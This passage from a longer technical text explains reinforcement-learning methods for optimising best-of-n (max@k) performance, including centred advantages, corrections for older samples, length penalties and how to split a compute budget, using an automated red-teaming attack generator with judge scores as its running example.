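Chow and colleagues train on the winner alone but subtract a baseline, the average score of winning attempts. In the example this baseline is about 0.5, so the safe attack gets zero and the risky one gets 0.1 on average, and the update correctly favors the risky attack. However, a winner that scores below the baseline gets a negative reward while the attempts it beat get zero, so training discourages the best attempt in the group but not the worse ones. Chow and colleagues also call the method sample-inefficient, especially for large n, because each group of n attempts provides only one training example.

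### Paying each attempt what it adds

The exact correction comes from choosing a better baseline. Start again from the rule that gives every attempt the group's best score. For any one attempt, let W be the best score among the other k − 1. W does not depend on the attempt itself, so subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged. The group's best score is the larger of r and W, and therefore

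max(r, W) − W = max(0, r − W)

An attempt's marginal reward is the amount by which it raises the group's best score. A losing attempt gets 0, because the best score would be the same without it. The winner gets its lead over the runner-up. Since this division has the correct average, giving the winner its full score rewards it too much, by the runner-up's score. If the four attacks form a single group, the winner should get 0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4, not 0.9.

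Tang and colleagues introduced this baseline for language models. Nishimori and colleagues later showed that the policy gradient for max@k needs only the average of this quantity over the other attempts that might have been in the group:

s(a) = E[max(0, r(a) − W)]

They call s(a) the expected improvement of attempt a. The gradient of max@k is k times the average of s(a)·∇log π(a), which has the same form as the ordinary training gradient, with s(a) in place of the score. In the example with two styles of attack, the expected improvement is close to 0 for the safe attack and 0.1 for the risky one.

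If two programs both pass every test, neither has a marginal reward, because removing either one would leave the best score unchanged. Bagirov and colleagues use a version of the rule that gives the winner its lead as a reward, but they subtract the highest score below the top one. If the next program passes 70% of the tests, both tied winners would receive 0.3. Ties at the top are common with test suites or coarse judges, and it is safer to subtract the best score among the other attempts, even when it equals the winner's own.

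### Averaging over every possible group

Each group gives a nonzero reward to at most one attempt. If sixteen attempts are split into two groups of eight, the generator learns nothing from fourteen of them. The trainer can do better by averaging each attempt's reward over every possible group of k drawn from the G attempts.

For k = 2, this means comparing each of the four attacks with each of the other three. The attack that scored 0.5 beats the one at 0 by 0.5, beats the one at 0.2 by 0.3 and loses to the one at 0.9, so its expected improvement is (0.5 + 0.3 + 0)/3, or 0.27. In order of score, the four attacks have expected improvements of 0, 0.07, 0.27 and 0.67.

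For larger groups, listing every subset soon becomes impossible: 64 attempts contain about 1.8 billion billion subsets of 32. Walder and Karkhanis avoid the listing by sorting the scores from lowest to highest. The i-th lowest score is the best in exactly C(i − 1, k − 1) subsets, since the other k − 1 members must come from the i − 1 attempts below it. The estimate of max@k is therefore a weighted sum of the sorted scores, with weights

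C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(G, k)

For the four attacks and k = 2, the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, and the estimate is 0.65.

The same counting gives the average best score of the groups that contain a particular attempt, which Takashiro and colleagues call u. Attempt i is itself the best member of C(i − 1, k − 1) groups. Any higher-scoring attempt j is the best member of C(j − 2, k − 2) groups that also contain i. Adding these up gives

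u_i = [C(i − 1, k − 1)·r_i + Σ_{j>i} C(j − 2, k − 2)·r_j] / C(G − 1, k − 1)

For the attack that scored 0.5, third from the bottom, this is (2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.9)/3 = 0.63. Subtracting the average best score of the other k − 1 attempts, here 0.37, recovers its expected improvement of 0.27 after rounding. Bagirov and colleagues derive the same weights differently.

Walder and Karkhanis show that the calculation takes time proportional to k + G log G, most of it spent on sorting. For the group sizes in common use, this is trivial next to the time needed to generate the attempts. Code written from the formulas is still worth testing on a small case, such as four scores that can be checked by hand, because Walder and Karkhanis thank a reader for correcting errors in three of their published equations.

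### Comparing groups of the same size

Expected improvement gives the right update on average, but it is never negative. The attack that scored 0 gets 0, and every other attack gets a push upward. Takashiro and colleagues point out that this makes Walder and Karkhanis's method noisier than necessary, because the upward pushes cancel only on average and, in any one group, favour whatever the generator happened to sample. Takashiro and colleagues also cite an earlier finding by Chung and colleagues that a baseline set too low can steer training toward worse actions.

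The pushes are all upward because expected improvement compares a group of k attempts with a group of k − 1, and an extra attempt can never lower the best score. But the number of draws in training is fixed, and making one output more likely makes others less likely, so a fair comparison is between groups of equal size. In their training method, MaxPO (Max@K Policy Optimization), Takashiro and colleagues define v as the average best score of all groups of k that leave the attempt out, and use u − v as the attempt's advantage.

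| | Attack scoring 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score minus mean | −0.40 | −0.20 | +0.10 | +0.50 |
| Expected improvement | 0 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| u, best of pairs with the attack | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| v, best of pairs without it | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| u − v | −0.23 | −0.23 | −0.03 | +0.50 |

The attack that scored 0.5 is above average, so ordinary training encourages it. But the best score averages 0.63 in pairs that include it and 0.67 in pairs that don't. It takes a place that the 0.9 attack might have filled, and when it is the better of the two, the best score is only 0.5. A generator with two tries should therefore produce slightly fewer attacks like it.

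The values of u − v always add up to zero. Each pair's best score counts toward u for the two attacks in the pair and toward v for the two outside it, so u and v have equal totals. The same holds for any k below G, although the number of attacks inside and outside each group changes. Takashiro and colleagues call such an advantage centred. Expected improvement is not centred, because its average is the gain from one more attempt, max@k − max@(k − 1), which in the example is 0.65 − 0.40 = 0.25.

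The weakest k attempts in a group always get the same value of u − v, because one of them can be the best of k only when the k attempts drawn are exactly the weakest k. At k = 2, the attacks scoring 0 and 0.2 both get −0.23. At k = 3, the bottom three all get −0.13 and the winner gets +0.40. With sixteen attempts and k = 8, the weaker half of each group gets the same value, so grading those attempts carefully doesn't make their advantages differ.

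#### Why the usual baseline fails

Ordinary training often uses a leave-one-out baseline, the average score of the other attempts. This works because the other attempts' scores do not depend on the attempt being evaluated. It fails with expected improvement because each attempt's expected improvement depends on how it compares with the others. A strong attempt lowers the expected improvements of the rest, and so lowers its own baseline.

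In the example, the other three attacks have an average expected improvement of 0.11 when they compete with the 0.9 attack and 0.17 when they compete only with one another. The 0.9 attack would receive the difference. Leave-one-out advantages would be −0.33, −0.24, +0.02 and +0.56. The +0.02 would encourage the 0.5 attack, which the correct update discourages.

Takashiro and colleagues correct this with a leave-two-out baseline. For attempt i, they recompute the expected improvement of every other attempt j against competitors that include neither i nor j, then average the results. In the example, the baselines are 0.23, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.17, and subtracting them from the expected improvements gives u − v exactly. They also prove that the same construction leads to u − v from any starting baseline that depends only on the other members of the group. Computing the baselines directly takes time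 proportional to G³, which they reduce to G².

There is also a shortcut. Every group of k either contains the attempt or leaves it out, so the overall average best score, m, is a weighted average of u and v. Rearranging gives

u − v = G/(G − k) · (u − m)

and m is simply the mean of u over the G attempts. A trainer can therefore compute u from the sorted scores, subtract its mean and multiply by a constant. In the example, subtracting 0.65 from u leaves −0.12, −0.12, −0.02 and +0.25, and doubling these gives the last row of the table.

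The order of these steps matters because most group-based training code subtracts the group mean from whatever rewards it receives. Passing it u gives the correct result up to scale, but passing it expected improvements gives −0.25, −0.18, +0.02 and +0.42, which again has the wrong sign for the 0.5 attack.

### Which published methods agree

Takashiro and colleagues rewrote the published max@k estimators in terms of u, v and w, where w is the average best score of k − 1 other attempts. The original papers use such different notation that the estimators look like competing methods. The comparison covers attempts sampled from the current generator, with k below G.

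| Method | Number for each attempt | Relation to u − v |
|---|---|---|
| Takashiro and colleagues | u − v | Identical |
| Chen and colleagues, 0-or-1 scores, before scaling | (G − k)/G · (u − v) | Same up to a constant |
| Chen and colleagues, as trained | The same, divided by a standard deviation | Same direction, scale varies by group |
| Bagirov and colleagues, group mean subtracted | k(G − k)/G² · (u − v) | Same up to a constant |
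| Bagirov and colleagues, as trained for comparison | The same, divided by a standard deviation | Same direction, scale varies by group |
| Walder and Karkhanis, as trained | k/G · (u − w) | Not centred, too high on average |
| Walder and Karkhanis, alternative | k/G · (u − G/(G − 1) · v) | Not centred, too low on average when scores are positive |

A constant factor has the same effect as changing the learning rate, so the centred methods differ mainly in whether they divide by a standard deviation. Chen and colleagues' formula gives the result their random groups would converge to if they drew every possible group. Walder and Karkhanis preferred the version in the second-to-last row because it had the least noise in their one-parameter test problem, but they suggest that others try both.

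Dividing by a standard deviation hides the constant but has a drawback with graded scores. If the judge had scored the four attacks 0.500, 0.502, 0.505 and 0.509, which are the original scores shrunk a hundredfold and shifted, the division would produce exactly the same advantages. Differences that may be only noise in the judge would then push the generator as hard as the difference between a useless attack and a serious one. Without the division, the push would be a hundred times weaker. For a red-teamer with a graded judge, the undivided form is usually the better starting point.

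None of the centred forms works when k equals G, because the only group of k then includes every attempt. The trainer can still give the winner a reward equal to its lead over the runner-up, or sample one more attempt. Even at k = G − 1, v is computed from a single group, so it is noisy.

### What successes and failures receive

With 0-or-1 scores, the centred advantage depends only on how many attempts in the group succeeded. If c of G attempts succeed, each success gets C(G − c, k)/C(G − 1, k), and the failures share an equal negative total. For a group of sixteen, each success gets:

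| Successes in the group | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.0002 |

The exact gradient also multiplies every entry by k. The table shows why hard prompts get extra weight. At k = 8, each success in a group with eight successes gets almost no weight, because another success would nearly always have been available.

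A lone success gets 1 at any k, and each of the fifteen failures gets −1/15. Once the trainer subtracts v, the reward in a group with one success is divided in the same proportions as in ordinary training, which bears on Qu and colleagues' objection that failures share the credit for a success. On prompts so hard that almost every success is the only one in its group, changing k therefore changes the size of the update but not which attempts it favours. If a centred method does badly on these prompts, the size of the updates is a more likely cause than shared credit.

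### Evidence that centring helps

Takashiro and colleagues first tested their method on small problems with a known correct gradient. Each problem had a fixed list of possible actions with random scores, and the generator drew eight at a time. With expected improvement alone and with MaxPO, the error of the average update kept shrinking as they averaged over more groups, up to a million. With the leave-one-out baseline, the error stayed roughly constant, which confirms that this baseline biases the update. MaxPO reduced the noise most when there were many actions, as there are in language generation, and when k was moderate relative to the group size.

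They also trained a small agent in a maze where each correct step earned a point and a wrong one soon ended the run. One of the two actions was correct in three quarters of the positions. With ordinary training, the agent learned to choose that action more than 90% of the time in positions it had not seen, so it rarely discovered the exceptions. With MaxPO, it continued to choose that action about 75% of the time, and its average return was higher than with ordinary training or uncentred expected improvement at every group size from 5 to 32.

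For language models, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, two open models, on mathematics problems with eight attempts per problem and k = 2. They then drew 1,024 attempts at each problem in five mathematics benchmarks. The figures are average percentages over the five:

| Model | Training | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | GRPO | 40.7 | 55.4 | 69.3 |
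| | Uncentred expected improvement | 37.2 | 55.1 | 70.6 |
| | MaxPO | 39.9 | 60.1 | 74.3 |
| Llama | GRPO | 22.4 | 42.9 | 62.1 |
| | Uncentred expected improvement | 20.1 | 42.5 | 63.5 |
| | MaxPO | 21.8 | 43.8 | 65.0 |

At 256 attempts, MaxPO beat the uncentred method by 3.7 percentage points for Qwen and 1.5 for Llama, which are relative gains of 5.2% and 2.4%. It scored higher on all five benchmarks for Qwen and on four of the five for Llama. It also beat GRPO with an added incentive for unpredictable output, which reached 70.9% for Qwen and 63.1% for Llama.

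The middle column is more relevant to someone who draws sixteen attempts. In that column, the uncentred method did slightly worse than ordinary GRPO on both models, even though it trained for the best of two attempts and GRPO trained for the average. In these experiments, the noise cancelled the benefit of the better objective, and centring restored that benefit.

Centring also recovered most of the lost single-attempt quality. Qwen's pass@1 fell by 3.5 points when the uncentred method replaced GRPO, and MaxPO recovered 2.7 of them. Llama's fell by 2.3 points, of which MaxPO recovered 1.7. Some of the decline in pass@1 seen at larger k in other experiments may therefore come from a noisy estimator. For example, Walder and Karkhanis subtracted a leave-one-out mean at k = 1, without which training diverged, but used uncentred expected improvement at larger k. Because these runs differed in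 centring as well as in k, their results may understate what a larger k can do.

To check that noise was responsible, Takashiro and colleagues tracked a proxy for gradient variance while training Llama. They calculated it from the running averages that the Adam optimiser keeps of each gradient and of its square, subtracting the square of the first average from the second. By the end of training, the proxy was 77.4% lower with MaxPO than with the uncentred method, averaged over three runs. They did not repeat the measurement on Qwen, where pass@256 improved more. They report the benchmark results without error bars, and two of the five benchmarks are contests with only 30 problems each, so the 1.5-point gain for Llama is weaker evidence than the 3.7-point gain for Qwen.

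Bagirov and colleagues' comparison of five methods on programming problems provides independent evidence. The methods had these max@128 scores:

| Division of the reward | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | LiveBench | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.710 | 0.598 | 0.241 | 0.226 | 0.619 |
| Winner only, less the mean | 0.702 | 0.593 | 0.222 | 0.242 | 0.609 |
| Winner only, less the runner-up | 0.678 | 0.557 | 0.235 | 0.230 | 0.546 |
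| All subsets, uncentred | 0.647 | 0.530 | 0.227 | 0.200 | 0.484 |
| All subsets, centred and scaled | 0.693 | 0.579 | 0.280 | 0.229 | 0.673 |
| All subsets, corrected for older attempts | 0.718 | 0.616 | 0.278 | 0.255 | 0.710 |

The centred method beat the uncentred one on all five benchmarks, by as much as 0.19 on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. The centred version also divides by a standard deviation, so centring may not explain the whole improvement. Averaging over subsets did not always help. A cruder rule, which rewards only the best attempt and subtracts the group mean, did better than the centred method on three of the five benchmarks. As with pass@128, only the last method beat the untrained model on CodeContests, and the same was true on LiveCodeBench.

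### Attempts from an older generator

When a trainer makes several updates from each batch, every update after the first uses attempts from a slightly older version of the generator. Of the estimators in the table, only the one in the last row deals with this. Ordinary training corrects for it by weighting each attempt by a ratio ρ, the attempt's probability under the current generator divided by its probability under the older one.

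With max@k, the correction has to weight each group of k attempts by the product of its members' ratios, so two groups with the same best score no longer count equally. The sorted-score shortcut depends on counting groups, so it fails when their weights differ, and computing the exact sum would mean listing every subset again.

Bagirov and colleagues approximate the product instead. They write each ratio as 1 + δ and assume that δ is small, which gives

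ρ₁ · … · ρ_k ≈ 1 + δ₁ + … + δ_k

The sum can again be computed by counting. For the groups in which attempt i is itself the best, the original count C(i − 1, k − 1) becomes

C(i − 1, k − 1)·(1 + δ_i) + C(i − 2, k − 2)·Σ_{l<i} δ_l

The second term accounts for the lower-scoring attempts that might share the group. A similar correction applies to groups in which another attempt is the best.

With three updates per batch, this method had the highest max@128 on four of the five benchmarks, each by a statistically significant margin. It scored 0.710 on MBPP, against 0.673 for the centred method, and the two were level on LiveBench.

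The approximation becomes less accurate as k or the ratios grow. If all eight attempts in a group have become 5% likelier, the exact weight is 1.48 and the approximation gives 1.40. If they have become 20% likelier, the exact weight is 4.30 and the approximation gives 2.60. Small changes per token also compound over long outputs, because an attempt's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token in a 256-token program, the longest that Bagirov and colleagues allowed, became 0.1% likelier, the whole program would become 29% likelier. Attempts that run to thousands of tokens could drift much further between updates. A trainer who wants to reuse attempts should log the ratios for whole attempts, and make only one update per batch if those ratios move far from 1.

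## When spreading effort over weak attempts pays

A generator can use a fixed number of tokens for sixteen quick attempts or four careful ones. The training reward influences which it learns to do, and rewarding every success encourages weaker attempts than rewarding only the best attempt. The derivations below are original to this text and use only elementary probability.

### Splitting a fixed budget

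Suppose a generator splits a budget B into equal, independent attempts. Each takes effort e and succeeds with probability p(e), so there are B/e attempts and the expected number of successes is B·p(e)/e. A reward for every success therefore favours the effort that maximises

p(e)/e

A principal who needs only one success cares about the chance of getting at least one, which is 1 − (1 − p(e))^(B/e). The effort that maximises this chance also maximises

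−ln(1 − p(e))/e

*When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (Dong and Shigida, 2026) proves an equivalent rule with money in place of effort. The most cost-effective solver is the one with the lowest value of the logarithm of its failure probability divided by its cost in dollars.

The second rule never gives a smaller effort than the first. The quantity it maximises, −ln(1 − p)/e, equals p/e multiplied by −ln(1 − p)/p. The second factor grows with p, from 1.03 at p = 0.05 to 1.39 at 0.5 and 2.01 at 0.8. An effort smaller than the one that maximises p(e)/e can't have a higher p/e. It can't have a higher p either, because a higher p at less effort would mean a higher p/e. Neither factor is larger at the smaller effort, so it can't give a higher value under the second rule.

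Suppose the budget is 16 and an attempt succeeds with probability 0.15, 0.5 or 0.8 at effort 1, 4 or 16:

| Effort per attempt | Attempts | Success rate of each | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.15 | 2.4 | 92.6% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 93.8% |
| 16 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 80.0% |

Rewarding every success favours sixteen weak attempts over four solid ones, while rewarding only the best attempt favours the four. The wrong choice loses only 1.2 points here, but the loss can be much larger. Suppose a short attempt succeeds 30% of the time and one four times as long succeeds 90% of the time. Four short attempts yield 1.2 expected successes and one long attempt yields 0.9, so rewarding every success favours the short attempts, even though they produce at least one success only 76% of the time, compared with 90% for the long attempt.

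Whether to merge m short attempts into one that is m times as long depends on the reward. If only the best attempt counts, merging helps when the long attempt's success rate exceeds the pass@m of the short ones. If every success is rewarded, merging helps only when the long attempt's success rate exceeds m times that of a short attempt, which is impossible once a short attempt succeeds more often than one time in m.

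This problem arises when attempts share an allowance or when the reward depends on length. It does not arise in ordinary training with a fixed number of attempts, because length isn't penalised and the generator benefits from anything that raises p. *Sample More to Think Less* (2025) describes a method that trains on only some of the attempts in each group. One version ranks the attempts by reward divided by length, which is close to maximising p(e)/e. That makes sense for a model that should answer concisely, but it's a poor fit for a red-teamer judged only on its best attack.

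With graded scores, the option with the lower expected total can have the higher expected best score. Suppose a budget covers either two long attempts that always score 0.5 or four short ones that each score 1 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise. The long attempts have the higher expected total, 1.0 against 0.8, but the short ones have the higher expected best score, 0.59 against 0.5. A designer with a graded scorer should therefore estimate the expected best score (max@n) directly for each way of splitting the budget.

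#### Overheads favour fewer attempts

Every attempt also has an overhead h that doesn't depend on its length, such as setting up an environment or calling a judge. The two rules then divide by e + h instead of e. In the budget example, any overhead above 0.29 makes rewarding each success favour effort 4 over effort 1, which is also the better choice when only the best attempt is used. Treating this overhead as part of the generator's effort can therefore correct the incentive without changing how the trainer counts successes.

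Choosing a winner can lose more correct answers than the extra attempts add. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five inexpensive models 100 programming problems each. With one attempt per problem, 419 of the 500 submissions were correct. Writing two programs and keeping the one that passed more of the public examples raised this to 450, with 31 gains and no losses. When each model instead wrote three programs and judged them itself, with as large an allowance for judging as for another attempt, only 376 were correct. Many of the losses occurred because the judge returned no usable choice, and keeping the first available program in those cases would have recovered 61 submissions. Choosing among the same three programs by public examples would have produced 453 correct submissions, only three more than choosing between two.

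### Charging for length when the number of attempts is fixed

Many systems fix the number of attempts and let their length vary. Suppose the principal draws k attempts and pays c for each unit of effort, so its net benefit is

1 − (1 − p(e))^k − c·k·e

A little more effort on one attempt raises its success rate by the slope of the curve, p′(e). This helps only if the other k − 1 attempts fail, so the value of the extra effort is

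p′(e)·(1 − p(e))^(k−1)

and, where the best effort lies between the extremes, this value equals c. The factor (1 − p)^(k−1), which also lowers the weight of easy prompts under pass@k, shrinks this value as k grows. For attempts that succeed half the time, extra effort is worth an eighth as much at k = 4 as at k = 1.

Suppose p(e) = 1 − 0.1^e, so one unit of effort gives a 90% success rate, and c = 0.23. The best effort per attempt is then 1/k. The table shows how often a generator trained at each k would succeed when used with different numbers of attempts.

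| k in training | Effort per attempt | 1 attempt drawn | 4 drawn | 16 drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 99.99% | Nearly 100% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 44% | 90% | 99.99% |
| 16 | 0.06 | 13% | 44% | 90% |

Weak attempts are right if the principal draws k of them. But if it trains at k = 16 and draws only four, success falls to 44%. Those four attempts also take less effort, but the net benefit is still only 0.38, compared with 0.67 for a generator trained at k = 4. A length penalty therefore makes it riskier to set k larger than n.

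#### Adding the charge to the advantage

The gradient of this net benefit leads to a simple rule. The trainer computes the centred advantage u − v from the scores alone and then subtracts the charge for length:

advantage = (u − v) − c·(e − ē)

where ē is the average effort of the other attempts in the group. Suppose four of sixteen attempts succeed, and one of these is long enough to incur a charge of 0.10 above its group's average. At k = 1, its advantage is 0.80 − 0.10, or +0.70. At k = 8, it is 0.08 − 0.10, or −0.02, so training discourages a correct attempt because the others would probably have supplied a success more cheaply. A charge that worked well at k = 1 can dominate the update after k rises.

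Walder and Karkhanis suggest that the raw score might combine test results with a term for brevity before the trainer converts it into a reward for the best of k. Only the winner's length then affects the group's best score. The weakest k attempts all receive the same advantage, however long they are, even though the principal pays for every token. Charging for length outside the maximum instead makes each attempt bear its own cost.

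Groups with no successful attempt need separate treatment, because their rewards differ only by length. Either arrangement then favors the shortest failure and can teach the generator to give up on prompts that need more effort. Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes this worse, because it scales even a tiny length penalty up to full strength.

*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) avoids the problem by applying its length penalty only to correct responses. It compares each one's length with that of the other correct responses in the group and penalizes length more on easy questions. But long incorrect responses then go unpenalized unless they exceed the maximum length, which has a separate penalty. A reasonable compromise for best-of-n is to apply the length penalty to every attempt in a group if at least one succeeds, and to none otherwise.

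Length penalties can also reduce variety. *Entropy-Guided Reasoning Compression* (2025) reports that shortening a model's reasoning makes its output more predictable, while improving performance through exploration makes it less so. Its method trains the model first for brevity, then for performance with wider sampling. This order suits a generator sampled many times because the last stage restores variety.

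### Spreading attempts over different approaches

Spreading attempts over approaches is a separate decision from making each one weaker. As in the earlier two-option example, suppose the generator can't tell which of two approaches a prompt needs: A works on 60% of prompts and B on the rest. With two independent attempts that each choose A with probability x, its chance of success is

1 − 0.6(1 − x)² − 0.4x²

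which is highest at x = 0.6, where it reaches 76%, against 60% for always choosing A. A single attempt from the same generator succeeds only 52% of the time. Assigning one attempt to each approach would always succeed.

To combine this with the budget example, suppose the right approach succeeds at the rates given there and the wrong one never does:

| Split of the budget | All attempts use A | Half use A, half use B |
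|---|---|---|
| 16 attempts of effort 1 | 55.5% | 72.8% |
| 4 attempts of effort 4 | 56.3% | 75.0% |
| 1 attempt of effort 16 | 48.0% | Not possible |

Dividing the attempts between the approaches adds more than 17 points, while replacing sixteen weak attempts with four solid ones adds at most about 2. A designer who sees too little variety should therefore change the approaches before shortening the attempts.

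#### Correlated failures

When all attempts use A, they all fail on the prompts where A can't work, so putting average success rates into the pass@k formula is again misleading. The averages are 9% for weak attempts and 30% for solid ones, so the formula predicts 77.9% for sixteen weak attempts and 76.0% for four solid ones. Both predictions are about 20 points too high, and they wrongly rank the sixteen weak attempts above the four solid ones.

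Correlation reduces the value of another attempt. If two attempts each succeed with average probability p and their outcomes have correlation ρ across prompts, the second one adds

p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)

to the chance of success. With p = 0.5, a second attempt adds 25 points if the outcomes are independent and 10 points if ρ is 0.6. A single attempt of twice the length would be better than two independent short ones only if it succeeded more than 75% of the time, but it would need to exceed only 60% when ρ is 0.6. Correlated failures therefore favour fewer, longer attempts, unless the generator can make its attempts differ in ways that matter.

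A trainer can estimate ρ from a batch by dividing the variance of the success rates across prompts by p(1 − p). The success rates have to be accurate, because noise in them inflates the estimate.

#### What a diversity bonus changes

Suppose the trainer adds a diversity bonus b whenever two attempts use different approaches. With ordinary rewards for each success, a bonus below 0.2 has no lasting effect, because always choosing A still earns the most reward. The generator reaches the ideal 60-40 mixture at b = 1, a bonus as large as the reward for a success. The right size depends on how often each approach works, which the designer usually doesn't know.

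A reward for the best of two already leads to the 60-40 mixture without a bonus. If A and B are the only options, adding a small bonus does little harm, with b = 0.5 lowering the success rate from 76% to just under 75.8%. But if there is also an approach C that never works, then once b exceeds about 0.49, the generator earns more reward by sometimes trying C, simply because C is different. At b = 1, it uses C for about 14% of attempts, and its success rate falls to 68%. A bonus is safer if it applies only to attempts that reach a minimum score.

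Neither kind of reward can ensure that independent draws try different approaches. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) describes training a small model to supply concepts that steer a larger model's attempts toward different ideas. Once trained, the small model adds less than 0.3% to the compute used for 128 attempts. Training it takes a lot of compute because evaluating eight sets of concepts for one problem requires generating and judging 1,024 attempts, which takes up about 94% of each training step. Where the useful approaches are already known, a designer can list them and assign one to each attempt.

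### Experiments on many short and few long attempts

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that an attempt needs enough effort to finish the task, but that beyond this point, making another attempt often helps more than lengthening an existing one.

Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, provide the clearest case against short attempts. The task is to determine which of two points in a network connects to a starting point. In a simplified model of reasoning on two separate paths of length L, they prove that L − 1 steps always suffice, while attempts of (L − 2)/2 steps or fewer do no better than guessing, however many are made. They also trained a small model on a harder kind of network and used best-of-n to pick its answer. For some lengths, shortening each attempt slightly meant that many more attempts were needed to keep the same accuracy.

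Practical tasks have similar thresholds. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares giving one run the full budget with splitting it equally among several runs. Splitting helps only once each run has enough tokens to make progress, and that threshold varies by benchmark. The gains were substantial on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and on the medical benchmark HealthBench, but much smaller elsewhere. Newer models generally gained less from splitting.

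Lengthening each attempt can still help when a model makes thousands of them. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025), four models made 5,000 attempts per problem on problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics. Three kept improving with longer attempts up to their token limits, while the fourth, Qwen3-235B-A22B, stopped improving at about 48,000 tokens. Thousands of attempts therefore did not make up for cutting each one short, but the comparison did not hold total tokens constant, so it doesn't show that longer attempts were the best use of tokens.

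#### Beyond the useful length

In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) extended a model's reasoning by adding "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. In one test, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as average reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, a majority vote over several independent attempts was up to 22% more accurate than one extended attempt.

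Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, report nearly the opposite. They compared three, six or nine parallel attempts with the same number of successive attempts that could build on earlier ones, and the successive attempts did better in 43 of 45 comparisons. In the most extreme comparison, Qwen3-235B solved 76.7% of a mathematics contest's problems with six successive attempts and 30.0% with six parallel ones.

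Differences in experimental design probably explain much of the disagreement. Ghosal and colleagues forced a model to continue after it was ready to answer, while Sharma and Chopra limited each parallel attempt to 4,096 tokens, which may be too few for a hard contest problem. Both combined parallel answers by voting. Voting can reject a correct answer that appears only once, even though a reliable scorer would select it, so neither experiment directly measures best-of-n.

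In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) compared the pass@k of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model in its usual long-reasoning mode and in a direct mode that skips the reasoning and writes the solution. With about 3,500 tokens per attempt, the usual mode had the higher pass@1, but the direct mode had the higher pass@k from k = 2 onward. With 700 tokens on one set of contest problems, the direct mode scored 51.3% and the usual mode 28.9%. The comparison at 3,500 tokens is more informative, because cutting reasoning off at 700 puts the usual mode at a disadvantage. On formal proofs, where software can check the answer, parallel attempts in the direct mode used up to four times fewer tokens in total than the usual mode.

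Dong and Shigida found a similar advantage on 216 Codeforces programming problems. For the same cost, independent attempts solved more of them than an agent working in several steps, even though the agent saved money by reusing stored parts of its prompt. These problems are self-contained, so the agent had less to learn from its surroundings than it would in a large codebase or a live system it was attacking.

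As a compromise, *Fractured Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) proposes stopping each line of reasoning at several points and sampling solutions from all of them. It reports that this gives a consistently higher pass@k than sampling only complete attempts with the same number of tokens. Solutions from the same line of reasoning share its early steps, so they may also share any mistakes in those steps.

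#### Agents with very large budgets

For agents that work for hours or days, an intermediate number of attempts often does best. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gave Kimi K2.7 a budget of 100 million tokens for a shape-packing puzzle and divided it among one, two, three, four, five or ten sessions. Three sessions did best, leading one session by 264 Elo points and ten sessions by 355, which on the standard Elo scale correspond to winning about 82% and 89% of pairwise comparisons. At small budgets, a single session was ahead. The researchers predicted the best number of sessions from the progress curve of a single session, which had its inflection point at 38 million tokens.

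*Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) compared one long run with the best of four runs a quarter as long on 13 research and engineering tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the long run averaged 0.47 and the best of four averaged 0.54. The best of four had the higher mean on nine tasks, tied on one and lost on three. Its clearest loss was on a code-breaking task, where it scored 141 and the long run scored 155. On another task, eight long runs ended with best scores between 68 and 100, and most of them kept refining similar ideas. With the same agents, a method that periodically started four fresh attempts from the best work so far averaged 0.78, well above both methods that divided the budget at the outset.

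*Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) likewise finds that the gain from choosing a good balance between successive rounds and parallel attempts depends on the task. A designer has to measure the best split on the intended task.

### Signs of wasteful spreading in training logs

Attempts that get shorter during training are a warning sign only if max@n is also flat or falling, where n is the number of attempts the principal actually draws. If max@k is still rising at a training k larger than n, the generator is learning to rely on more attempts than the principal will draw, and the remedy is to lower k to n. If k already equals n, the length penalty is too high.

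If attempts get shorter mainly in groups where none succeed, the generator is probably learning to end unsuccessful attempts early. Removing the length penalty from those groups should stop this. If many failures end at the token limit, the attempts are too short for the task, and the budget should go to fewer, longer ones.

*Don't Overthink it* (2025) reports that, among answers to the same question, the shortest were up to 34.5% more accurate than the longest. Length may reflect difficulty here, because an attempt that goes wrong tends to keep searching. If failures are much longer than successes and rarely recover late, stopping long attempts early frees tokens for new ones. Shortening every attempt is riskier. *DeepCompress* (2025) finds that shorter responses do better at pass@1, but longer ones usually overtake them as k grows. The comparison doesn't equalise total tokens, so it is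 stronger evidence for caution about cutting length than for making attempts longer.

When most attempts in a group succeed, the group is usually too large. At a success rate of 0.5, at least one of four attempts succeeds 94% of the time, and the next twelve attempts add only 6 percentage points. It is better to draw fewer attempts on such prompts and move the budget to harder ones. Chow and colleagues similarly found that, with the best settings chosen for each mathematics problem, easier problems did well with few attempts and a low temperature, while harder ones needed more attempts and a higher temperature.

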